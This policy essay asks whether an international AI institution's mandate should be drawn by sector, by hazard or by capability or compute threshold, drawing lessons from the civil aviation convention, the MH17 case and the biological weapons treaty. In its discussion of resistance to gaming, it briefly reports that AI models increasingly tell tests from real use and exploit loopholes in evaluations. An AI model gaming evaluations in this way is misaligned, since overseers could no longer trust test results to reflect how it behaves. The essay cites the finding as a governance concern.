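# How to draw the scope of an international AI institution: by domain or by capability threshold

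## What the scope of an institution decides

The scope of an international institution is the range of things, actors and activities that it may deal with. States set that range in a clause of the institution's founding charter, the scope rule, which can be as broad as "civil aviation" or as narrow as a list of named chemicals. Since 2023, companies, scholars and governments have debated whether artificial intelligence (AI) needs its own international institution, and anyone drafting a charter for one would have to specify which AI systems it covers. Drafters have two main options. They can name a domain, such as aviation or biological weapons, and cover any AI used in it, or they can set a capability threshold, a stated level of what a model can do, and cover every model above it regardless of use.

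Nearly everything else in an institution's charter depends on the clause that sets its scope. Suppose a charter requires developers to report new models before release, gives inspectors access to data centres, and commits member states to stop any project that fails the institution's safety tests. If a company's model falls outside the scope, the company doesn't have to report it, inspectors have no right to examine it, and the company's government can let the project continue without breaking its commitment.

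The World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, whether a state's use of nuclear weapons in armed conflict would be legal. The court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) reports that the judges found, by 11 votes to 3, that they could not give the opinion because the question fell outside the WHO's scope. The WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but it may do so whether or not their use is legal. The court explained that international organisations lack the general competence of states. They work under a "principle of speciality" and hold only the powers that states gave them. The same would apply to an AI institution. If its founders leave out a hazard, its staff will probably have to wait for an amendment before they can act, however well they understand the danger.

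In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) separates what a regulation covers (its material scope) from whom it binds, where it applies and when. Disputes about AI institutions are mostly about material scope, and Schuett sorts the possible criteria for it into how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do. Domain-based mandates rest on the use of a system or the harm it does, and capability thresholds on what it can do. How a system is made matters mainly because institutions can use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for the model's abilities, which are far harder to check.

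### Two meanings of "domain"

A "domain" can be defined by sector or by hazard. A sector mandate covers a field of activity, as the mandate of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport, does. An autopilot built on a neural network falls under a sector mandate for aviation even if it is harmless. A hazard mandate covers a kind of harm, such as biological weapons, wherever it arises. If the hazard is chemical weapons, the mandate covers a program that designs nerve agents, whether a drug company or a student runs it.

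Both kinds of rule work best when a technology is confined to one area of use, and general-purpose models are not. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines "general-purpose AI" as models and systems "capable of performing a wide variety of tasks across different contexts". Besides chatbots, the category includes image generators, robot controllers and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It also includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt such models to many tasks. A model can therefore count as general-purpose even if it is useless outside biology. The narrower term "frontier model" means a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

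A developer trains such a model once, adjusting numbers called weights until the model performs well. Hospitals, banks and software firms then build products on the same weights. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) argues that training establishes what the model can do, that every system built on it inherits those capabilities, and that no single application reveals them. An aviation regulator who examines a flight-planning assistant will look at flight planning. The regulator has no reason to ask whether the underlying model can also write malware, and no mandate to act if it can.

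A hazard mandate does better here, since a body for biological weapons could examine the model itself. But one model can carry several hazards. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software during a competition, models that give expert-level laboratory instructions, and the possibility of systems that operate outside anyone's control. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If each hazard had its own institution, all of them would have to test the same weights at the same company, and none would be responsible for a danger nobody had foreseen.

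National rules suggest that an institution pieced together from existing regulators would be domain-based by default. Schwab and colleagues reviewed each provision in the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Four in five of the governing bodies they mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Prohibitions addressed what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, which means that enforcement comes only after harm. These findings don't prove that domain rules work badly, because the study counts provisions, only 22 percent of them in binding law, in places with limited power over developers abroad.

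Some scholars think the default is right. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulation target use cases and their impact instead of technical specifications, and that lawmakers use technical proxies sparingly. An example from Schuett supports this view. An industrial robot and a vending machine can both manipulate physical objects, so a rule based on that ability would cover both, even though vending machines don't need inspectors. But Schuett also expects naming applications to be less fruitful for very general systems, and doubts that anyone can define generality precisely enough for law.

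Much of this disagreement depends on where someone can still stop the harm. If an employer screens applicants with a biased model, a rule about hiring is enough, because a regulator can enforce it against the employer. But no regulator is present when a stranger downloads a model's weights and asks for help with a pathogen. A developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and users can more easily remove the safeguards on such models. A rule for that case has to bind the developer before release, so it must specify which models it covers.

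### Triggers and proxies

Every scope rule needs a trigger, the observable event that brings it into operation. For a sector mandate the trigger is usually obvious, such as a manufacturer applying to install a system in an aircraft. For a capability threshold it is less obvious, because a capability such as skill at designing viruses can't be observed directly. Someone has to test for it, and the result depends on how good the tests are. Drafters therefore tend to use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines its own subject by benchmark performance, but acknowledges that regulators more commonly set thresholds in computing power, revenue or expenditure.

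Rules can reasonably rely on proxies. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a proxy for safe driving. Some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 40, but drivers can read a speedometer, while a sign that said "drive safely" would give them little guidance. The example comes from *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI. The article adapts a concern from technical AI safety to law: that a system will pursue an easily measured goal instead of the intended one. It compares a rule's purpose, the text lawmakers wrote to serve that purpose, and the effects of the text once courts and agencies enforce it. A rule is misspecified when it relies on a proxy and its effects fail to serve its purpose. It may be over-inclusive, covering cases it need not, or under-inclusive, missing cases it should cover.

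The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 left a gap because it used "in orbit" as a proxy for "able to strike from space". The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". It soon became clear that the Soviet Union had plans for a Fractional Orbital Bombardment System, which would send a missile into an orbital path and bring it down on its target before it had circled the Earth once. An object is not in orbit until it has completed a circuit, so the system did not violate the treaty, even though it could evade the American early-warning network. The United States had to extend that network, and the Soviet Union did not agree to an explicit ban on fractional orbital missiles until 1979.

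"Frontier" has a similar weakness. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* observes that the word is a proxy for something like "capable enough to endanger the public", and that some models that are neither highly capable nor broad might also be dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* covers models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks, but acknowledges that a system trained on certain kinds of data could score poorly on those benchmarks and still be dangerous in one area. The number of systems this definition covers also changes with the speed of progress, even if the risk stays the same. Training compute can also become a less reliable measure of capability. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from extra computation while a model is in use, neither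 of which is included in the compute used for the initial training run.

### The proposals of 2023

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever expected the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, for the most powerful AI. Any effort above "a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold" would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would operate without licences or audits. The authority would focus on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

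OpenAI offered capability and compute as alternative thresholds, without putting a number on either. Capability is what makes a system dangerous, and compute is a proxy for it. This vagueness is forgivable in a short statement of initial thinking, but anyone turning the proposal into a treaty would have to choose between the two thresholds, which would cover different models.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) draws instead on civil aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, not firms. States could then refuse imports whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. The proposal borrows its certification system from aviation, but it sets its scope by excluding AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes and then concentrating on frontier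 models, which it defines as broadly useful models capable enough to endanger public safety. It therefore uses a capability criterion, as does the OpenAI plan, which is based on nuclear inspection.

How exact an institution's scope rule must be depends on its job, and not every institution would regulate. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) groups eight governance functions into four institutional models. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus about opportunities and risks. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing resources and models they need for safety work. A scientific commission can work with an imprecise boundary,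 because an error would only add a chapter on something marginal to its report. A body that monitors compliance needs a more exact rule, because it will face an argument over every borderline case.

Ho and colleagues raise this difficulty for their Governance Organization. They note that AI, unlike nuclear material, already had billions of users, and that someone would have to decide which tools stay uncontrolled as each year's frontier models become outdated and widely available. *International AI Institutions*, a review of forty-nine proposals for new bodies, lists as an open question which rules should govern changes to an institution's mandate as the technology develops.

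### Five tests for a scope rule

Schuett derives requirements for legal definitions from European and American law and good legislative practice. Under these requirements, definitions should be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive, and they should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. A treaty between rival states also has to deal with evasion by sophisticated parties and refusal to join. Five tests cover most of what matters for such a treaty.

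*Coverage* is whether the rule covers the dangerous cases and excludes the harmless ones. With general-purpose models, this is hard to get right in borderline cases, such as a small biology model with no other abilities or a very capable model that its developer uses only internally.

*Observability* is whether an outsider can tell that the trigger has occurred. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recommends that each element of a legal definition correspond to something people can observe or document, so that authorities can verify compliance objectively. Verification is harder between states than within one, because the host government may distrust the inspector.

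A scope rule also needs *durability*. It should still pick out the right models after years of progress, or the charter should at least let someone update it quickly. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, warns that institutions are difficult to change once they exist. Amending a treaty may also need the consent of a state that wants to keep a loophole. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends frequent review and a clear statement of purpose in the text, which would let whoever updates the rule see what the proxy was for.

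*Resistance to gaming* matters because the parties will know the rule. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, observe that metrics become less reliable when people optimise for them, and that developers now organise entire pipelines around performance on tests and safety audits. A company near a threshold has an incentive to land just below it. Unlike speed limits and missile treaties, a threshold based on measured capability applies to something that can behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

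Finally, scope affects *acceptability to states*, without which the other four have little practical effect. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* identifies four conditions that push states towards international rules: harms that cross borders, firms that can move to the laxest jurisdiction, unequal capacity to govern, and a need for systems to work together. It uses these conditions to assess different areas of governance, and finds strong benefits in internationalising model evaluations and incident monitoring, but lower or mixed benefits for data privacy and bias mitigation. Ho and colleagues note that more intrusive monitoring makes agreement harder to reach. A threshold set directly on a model's ability to help build weapons might provide the best coverage, but inspectors would need the results of a developer's most sensitive tests to enforce it. The states with the leading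 developers are the most likely to refuse.

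## Mandates limited to one sector: the civil aviation model

Advocates of an international AI body often point to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which has 193 member states, including rivals that disagree on much else. Its charter, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, sets its scope. The convention, which the United Nations published in 1948, is usually called the Chicago Convention, after the city where 52 governments negotiated it in about five weeks at the end of 1944.

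### The line between civil and state aircraft

ICAO's legal scope depends on the service an aircraft performs. Article 3 applies the Convention to civil aircraft and excludes state aircraft, a category that includes any aircraft "used in military, customs and police services". A helicopter that ferries oil workers is a civil aircraft, but it becomes a state aircraft if the police buy it and use it for patrols. Although people sometimes credit ICAO with a "commercial focus", an aircraft does not have to be commercial to be in scope. The Convention covers a private plane that its owner flies abroad on holiday, and it also covers an airline owned entirely by a government.

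Confusing "civil" with "commercial" would matter in an AI charter. A body for "commercial AI" might have no authority over a university laboratory or a volunteer project that gives its model away, however capable their models, whereas a body for "civil AI", in ICAO's sense of "civil", would cover both.

ICAO separates commercial flying from other flying only in the annexes to the Convention, which contain its technical standards and set how much each operator has to do. The Convention itself determines who is covered. Annex 6, on the operation of aircraft, has one part for international commercial air transport and another for international general aviation, which includes private and business flights. Airline passengers can't inspect the engines or the pilot's training record, which is a good reason to hold airlines to stricter rules than private owners.

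Some rules still apply to state aircraft. Under Article 3, they may not enter another country's airspace without permission, and governments that write rules for their own military aircraft must have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft". Article 8 covers pilotless aircraft, which were still a novelty in 1944. An aircraft "capable of being flown without a pilot" needs special authorisation before it flies without one over another country, and states must control such flights so that they don't endanger civil aircraft.

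Article 8 restricts only flight, though it looks a little like a capability threshold because it identifies machines by what they can do. A drone in a hangar needs no authorisation, because it can't hurt anyone until it takes off. One of the main disputes about AI scope rules is whether the same holds for an AI model that its developer has trained but not released.

### How the rules change and what gives them force

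Article 37 requires ICAO to adopt international standards on eleven listed subjects, among them airworthiness, air traffic control, crew licensing, and maps, and on any other matter that concerns the "safety, regularity, and efficiency of air navigation". ICAO has since added annexes on aircraft noise and on security against hijackers, neither of which was among the eleven subjects. A sector mandate can therefore expand considerably without an amendment, provided the new problem concerns aviation.

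A new annex, or a change to an existing one, starts with a vote in the Council, a body of 36 states elected by the full membership. Article 90 requires two-thirds of the Council, currently 24 states, to vote for an annex. The Council then sends the text to all members, and a state that does nothing has in effect agreed. The text takes effect within three months, or after a longer period if the Council sets one, unless a majority of members, currently 97 of 193, register disapproval.

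Amending the Convention itself is much harder. Under Article 94, two-thirds of the Assembly, where every member has a vote, must approve the change. At least two-thirds of all members must then ratify it, and even then it binds only the states that have done so. ICAO's founders put the details in annexes, and an AI institution that needs to keep up with the technology could do the same with a compute or capability figure, so that a committee can revise it in months.

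Governments tolerate the quick procedure because they can opt out. Under Article 38, a state that finds a standard impracticable, or thinks it needs a different rule, must notify ICAO of the difference, within sixty days if the standard has been amended. The Council then informs every other state. A state can therefore depart from a standard, but if it reports honestly, the other states will know.

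ICAO audits each country's system of aviation oversight, including its laws and licensing, and publishes how well the country meets its standards. According to Trager and colleagues, the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls below ICAO standards, and China accepts foreign crew licences only if the requirements behind them at least match ICAO's minimum. Such refusals have a basis in Article 33 of the treaty, which obliges states to recognise each other's certificates only when the issuing state has met the minimum standards.

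So most of the pressure comes from countries with large aviation markets, while ICAO supplies the information and the common standard. ICAO also helps states that fall short. After an audit of the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there to fix the problems.

Trager and colleagues cite the accident record as evidence that the arrangement works. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Flying has become far safer, but those figures don't isolate ICAO's contribution, because engines, navigation and pilot training all improved over the same 75 years. Trager and colleagues themselves attribute much of the effect to national regulators, airlines and airports working within ICAO's framework.

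### When the harm comes from the excluded side

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Investigators from five countries concluded that the weapon was a Russian-made Buk surface-to-air missile, according to Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025). The airliner was fully within ICAO's scope, but the missile crew was almost entirely outside it. The crew needed no licence from a civil regulator, and no safety audit would have covered them.

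ICAO's members had tried to close this gap thirty years earlier. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace. The following May the Assembly approved ICAO's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1984), which added Article 3 bis. The article forbids states to fire on civil aircraft in flight or to endanger the people on board when intercepting one. An annex could have gone through in months, but it could not have imposed these rules. The protocol needed 102 ratifications to come into force and did not get them until October 1998.

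Article 3 bis extends the Convention by prohibiting states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It doesn't regulate military aircraft or missiles themselves, and ICAO still can't inspect them. The rule therefore applies to a missile battery only when someone fires it at an airliner.

Under Article 84, the ICAO Council decides disputes about the Convention that states can't settle by negotiation. In March 2022, Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia over Flight MH17 under Article 3 bis. In *ICAO Council Decision on Jurisdiction in MH17 legal proceedings*, the Australian Foreign Minister announced that the Council had upheld its power to hear the case. Russia denied that the Council had this power and left the proceedings in June 2024. On 12 May 2025, ICAO announced that the Council had ruled the claims well founded in fact and in law. This was the Council's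 first ruling on the merits of a dispute between members.

Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice that September. Its application states that "the Convention does not apply to situations of armed conflict" (The Moscow Times, 2025). According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Russia's main argument is that Article 89 has this effect, so the Council had no jurisdiction. Article 89 provides that in case of war the Convention does not affect the "freedom of action" of the states involved, and that a state can claim the same freedom by declaring a national emergency and notifying the Council. Russia's reading would leave Article 3 bis with little effect in the places where people are most likely to fire missiles at aircraft. But the wording gives that reading some support, and the judges have to decide what it means.

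Article 86 suspends Council decisions during an appeal, except those about an airline, which stay in force unless the Council decides otherwise. More than twelve years after the attack, the families therefore have a finding against Russia that has no binding force for now. Russia was still pressing its case in November 2026 and intended to use it to expose bias among the investigators, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026).

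MH17 is not the only such case. Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, Flight PS752, in January 2020, and four states brought the dispute to the Council. According to Perepechko's *UIA Flight PS752 Crash. Iran appeals court decision to consider case*, Iran objected that they had not properly tried to negotiate first. The Council accepted the case in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the same court a month later, according to the ICJ's *Iran files an application against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom* (2025).

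ICAO has the same problem with satellite navigation interference, since it may protect civil aircraft but can't regulate the source of the danger. Its Council described interference from Russia as a "serious and continuous risk" to civil aviation. Using the means available to it, the Council asked Russia to report within thirty days on what it had done to stop the interference, and agreed to consider taking the matter to the Assembly, according to ICAO's record of the decision. In September 2026, ICAO warned that the risk of weapons hitting civil aircraft was growing worldwide, and urged military and civilian authorities to coordinate better.

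Excluding military aircraft made ICAO's founding treaty possible, and the treaty has been useful. Governments still fighting a world war in 1944 would hardly have let an international organisation regulate their air forces. But when states limit an institution's scope to protect their own freedom, that scope won't necessarily cover the most dangerous activities, and the gap may be larger for AI than for aviation.

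### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues' proposed International AI Organization is the most detailed attempt to apply ICAO's design to AI. It would certify countries and leave governments to regulate their own companies.

The organisation would first write minimum standards with national regulators. It would then check whether each country had put those standards into law and could enforce them. A country that passed would receive a certificate. Besides barring imports that contain AI from uncertified countries, participating states could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips and other inputs. This approach follows the pattern of ICAO's audits and the FAA's bans, but the restrictions would apply to almost any product with AI in it rather than only to airlines.

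Inspecting countries instead of companies would let fewer company secrets cross borders. An inspector who checks a leading developer's safety work may learn how the developer trains its models, and could pass this on. Under the proposal, American officials would inspect American companies and Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor firms on its behalf.

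Trager and colleagues also suggest that certification could require a country to write the trade bars into its own law. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort, which every government would rather leave to others. If the bars were already law, a government would have to make an effort not to punish. But if one large market left the agreement, others might follow and the scheme could unravel. Certification would also be harder to launch, since the founders would have to commit to the bars in advance.

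They sketch standards with three kinds of licence. Developers would need a licence for each frontier model that takes more than a set amount of computation to train, for example 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Companies that train models above a certain amount of computation would also need a licence for the company itself. Data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips would need a third kind, and could not sell computing power to unlicensed firms or projects. So the plan that most resembles civil aviation covers only civilian AI, but within that domain compute thresholds determine which developers need a licence.

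It is doubtful that market access would work as well for AI as for airlines. The Chicago Convention gives each aircraft a single nationality, that of the state where it is registered, and every aircraft on an international flight carries marks that show it. Officials at the airport where it lands may search it and check its papers. A model's weights are a file that can be copied to dozens of countries within hours, and nobody can tell by looking at a piece of software which model wrote parts of it. Trager and colleagues want importing states to ask where the AI was trained, which would at least give a model something like a nationality. They acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve.

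They also acknowledge that the great powers have broadly the same interest in safe air travel, while in AI some governments might use the organisation's monitoring to learn about a rival's best companies. Setting a good standard may also require secret knowledge. To decide how much training compute should trigger a licence, officials need to know how much capability the latest algorithms can get out of a given amount, which a leading state may not want to share.

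### What the civilian limit buys and costs

Trager and colleagues give several reasons for leaving out military AI. In 2022, private companies produced the overwhelming majority of the most advanced models, and American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the American government. Civilian rules also seemed feasible because governments were already discussing them at home, whereas arms control is slow and often fails. They add that military AI usually draws on civilian technology, so civilian standards would have some influence on it. Inspectors could also test their methods on civilian systems first.

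These are good reasons to start with civilian AI, but weaker reasons for a charter that could never cover anything else. Trager and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they want work on military AI to continue in parallel. In the meantime, excluding military AI makes the treaty easier to accept, because a defence ministry that would block any treaty giving foreigners a view of its programmes has less cause to block this one.

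How much a civilian-only mandate leaves out depends on what "civilian" means, and the proposal uses two tests. Trager and colleagues define civilian AI as all AI except what is "built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes", such as military or intelligence work. That is a test of who builds a system. But they also say the distinction is based on the "application context of the technology", which is a test of how people use it. Both tests exclude a missile guidance program that an army writes for itself. They give different answers when an army licenses a chatbot company's best model and connects it to its planning software. The model remains civilian under the first test, but the army's use of it falls outside the institution's reach under the second.

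ICAO can decide whether an aircraft is in scope by how it is being used, because an aircraft does one job at a time. A helicopter on police patrol isn't also carrying oil workers, but the same model weights can answer questions from a hospital and an air force in the same second. If military use took the whole model out of scope, a developer could escape inspection by signing a single defence contract. If it took out only the military use, inspectors could still examine the model, but not what may be its most dangerous application.

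The first test avoids that problem and would probably be better for a treaty, since inspectors could examine a company's model before anyone used it. But a government could shield a project by putting it under the direct authority of its defence ministry. The definition would then exclude the project, even if the researchers, chips and model stayed the same. Governments would be more tempted to do this if the institution had more power over civilian projects.

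The limit also depends on private companies staying ahead of militaries, and Trager and colleagues say the companies lead "at least for now". They warn that competition between militaries can be much fiercer than competition between firms, and that states that are behind may have the strongest incentive to cut corners. By their account, some of the most reckless development would be military and therefore outside the institution's mandate. If a military laboratory lost control of a model or had one stolen, the effects would not be confined to the military, just as the missile that hit MH17 struck a civilian aircraft.

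### Civilian-only clauses in AI instruments

Governments have already written similar limits into the first international instruments on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members.

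Article 3 of the Framework Convention treats defence and security differently. It excludes matters relating to national defence entirely, without a reminder that international law still applies. A party also need not apply the Convention to activities that protect national security, but on the understanding that these activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. A government that uses AI to monitor its own population can therefore invoke the security exemption but remains bound by its other human rights obligations.

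The European Union's AI Act, which otherwise regulates largely by listing risky uses, has a narrower exclusion for AI systems marketed or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" resolves much of the difficulty over shared models. If a company sells the same system to a ministry of defence and to employers, the Act still covers the sale to employers. A treaty could borrow this wording, though the military's own use would remain exempt.

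In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution limits both to the non-military domain. The panel's forty experts are to summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks each year, and the Dialogue is a forum for governments and others to discuss AI governance. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, and the resolution set the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027.

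The limit matters less for these two bodies than it would for a regulator, because neither can inspect or forbid anything. An expert on the panel who studies whether general-purpose models can find flaws in software will learn much that applies to military hacking, even if the panel's report doesn't cover military uses. The limit affects the Dialogue more, because governments can discuss a company's release policy there but not a rival's plans for AI in its command systems, which may be the subject they most need to discuss. The United Nations has other forums for autonomous weapons, but these cover only part of military AI, and their talks have been slow.

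### Expertise, context and models with many uses

ICAO's scope is limited to aviation as well as to civilian use, and the argument for keeping AI oversight inside such sectors rests mainly on expertise. Article 56 of the Chicago Convention requires members of the Air Navigation Commission, which proposes changes to the annexes, to have experience in "the science and practice of aeronautics". After a serious accident, Article 26 requires the country where it happened to hold an inquiry and share the findings with the country that registered the aircraft. Aviation regulators have learned from decades of such inquiries which small faults kill people. Staff at a general AI agency would know a great deal about neural networks but might not know why a half-second delay that nobody notices in a chatbot matters during a landing.

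Context can also determine whether there is any harm at all. Trager and colleagues describe a security firm that uses AI to look for weaknesses in a client's software. In other hands the same process would be an attack, and no technical feature reliably distinguishes the two. Examining the model alone would show an official only that it can do both, but someone who knows the firm, the client and the contract can tell which is happening.

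The common objection to the aviation analogy, that an aircraft has one function and an AI model has many, is too simple. People can use aircraft to smuggle, to spy and to carry weapons, and the Chicago Convention has articles on munitions, cameras and the misuse of civil aviation. But each of these abuses involves a flight, so an authority that controls airports, airspace and pilots' licences has some hold over all of them, including those that nobody thought of in 1944.

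The uses of a general-purpose model have no such common point outside the model. Recruitment, malware and chemistry homework involve different people, places and laws. Even specialised systems can have capabilities that the regulator of their field does not expect. Trager and colleagues cite a system for designing drug molecules that showed unexpectedly dangerous capabilities after researchers made small changes to it. A medicines agency tests the drugs that a company submits for approval, so it would have no reason to ask what else the company's software could design.

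Trager and colleagues leave open whether governments should regulate AI through one agency or many, but they expect a central agency to be more effective because legislatures would struggle to write separate standards for every use. A better reason is that sector regulators would all have to test the same model, as would separate bodies for each hazard.

Article 33 of the Chicago Convention could be a template for dividing the work between a general AI body and sector regulators. Under it, a country accepts another's airworthiness certificate without repeating the tests, provided the standards behind it are high enough. A body that examined general-purpose models could issue similar certificates, and ICAO or a medicines agency could rely on them while testing what the finished product does in a cockpit or a clinic. Aviation experts would then not need expertise in malware. But the certifying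 body would still need its own scope rule, and the rule could not be based on a sector because general-purpose models don't belong to one.

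## Prohibitions defined by purpose: the biological and chemical weapons conventions

A treaty can also set its scope by what people intend to do with a thing. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans any germ or toxin that a state holds without a peaceful reason, with no list of banned germs and no technical limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 applies the same principle to poisons. Lawyers call such a clause a general-purpose criterion. It covers every agent, known or unknown, unless someone holds it for permitted ends. The term is unrelated to general-purpose AI models, but the comparison is useful because germs and chemicals, like those models, have many legitimate uses.

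### Article I, phrase by phrase

The BWC opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). The treaty has only 15 articles, and UNODA counts 189 member states.

In Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, each state promises "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain certain biological agents, toxins and weapons. The promise holds in wartime and against an enemy that has broken it. The article doesn't mention use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned, but member states have since declared that any use would also violate Article I.

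The Biological Weapons Convention first covers "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins". The word "other" extends the ban beyond microbes. Prions, the infectious proteins that cause mad cow disease, were named only in 1982, but they fit the original wording. The next phrase, "whatever their origin or method of production", covers ricin whether it comes from castor beans or a laboratory. It also covers agents made with techniques that the drafters could not have described in detail. Scientists first spliced genes from one organism into another at about the time the treaty opened for signature, and in 2002 a team in New York State built infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, using DNA bought by mail order.

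The treaty lets a state hold agents only of "types" and in "quantities" that it can justify by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work prevents disease, as vaccines do, and protective work includes testing masks and detectors. A clinic that treats muscle spasms needs a few billionths of a gram of botulinum toxin per patient, so a state that keeps kilograms of it would have to explain why it needs so much. Some types of agent are hard to justify in any quantity, such as a bacterium altered to resist every known antibiotic and made easier to spray.

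Article I also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins" for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. This ban depends on an object's design, which an inspector can at least examine.

The BWC therefore covers a narrow class of hazards but is not limited to particular technologies. It does not cover computer viruses or nerve agents made of simple chemicals, but it covers a new way of making a pathogen as soon as someone invents it.

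Member states confirm this reading at review conferences, which they hold roughly every five years. In their 2006 declaration, reproduced in a United Nations conference paper (2011), they called the convention "comprehensive in its scope" and said it covers all agents "naturally or artificially created or altered". That wording plainly includes an organism built from purchased DNA, although the declaration does not name synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms. According to the Royal Society's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, a 2015 scientific meeting in Warsaw found no developments outside the treaty's scope, but concluded that the technical barriers to acquiring and using a biological weapon had eroded significantly.

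These declarations need consensus at the conference but no ratification, so they avoid the slow amendment process. *New Hope after the Sixth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2007) describes them as "extended understandings" through which the treaty evolves. They can also settle new practical questions. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that screening orders for synthetic DNA is compatible with the treaty, and recommends that states recognise this explicitly.

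### A purpose cannot be read off a flask

The wording has lasted well, but it gives an inspector little to look for. Fluegel (2025) points out in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the equipment and processes that make a medicine can also make a weapon, so an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a covert programme. Some experts have concluded that true verification may be impossible. Laboratory visits also raise fears about trade secrets, and a laboratory can clean up quickly before inspectors arrive.

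The Soviet Union took advantage of this almost at once. It joined the BWC and then expanded its weapons programme, partly inside a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from the site, but the treaty gave it no right to inspect, and Moscow kept to its story until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role in 1992.

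People can disagree about the purpose of a program even when they know the facts. In September 2001, The New York Times reported that the Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs. American officials said the work was defensive because it showed how such a weapon would perform. Others in the government doubted that the treaty allowed it.

The BWC has no body that can settle such a dispute. A state can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Russia did both in 2022, when it accused the United States of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained. Even if the proposal had won enough votes, the United States could have vetoed it.

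### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the Cold War, member states tried to add an inspection system. A group of government experts first studied which verification measures might work. According to a United Nations paper (1994), they left some technical questions open, including the "identity of agents, types and quantities", so they had not settled how to apply the central phrase of Article I.

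Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995 and soon ran into disagreement over definitions. Inspectors need to know which laboratories to visit and what to count there, so many delegations wanted definitions, lists of agents and thresholds. Others feared that a list would narrow the ban, since a state could claim that anything missing from it was allowed. According to a United Nations record of the talks, opponents argued that defining the terms of Article I would amend the convention without going through the amendment procedure, while supporters argued that definitions were "indispensable" for verification and would not amend anything.

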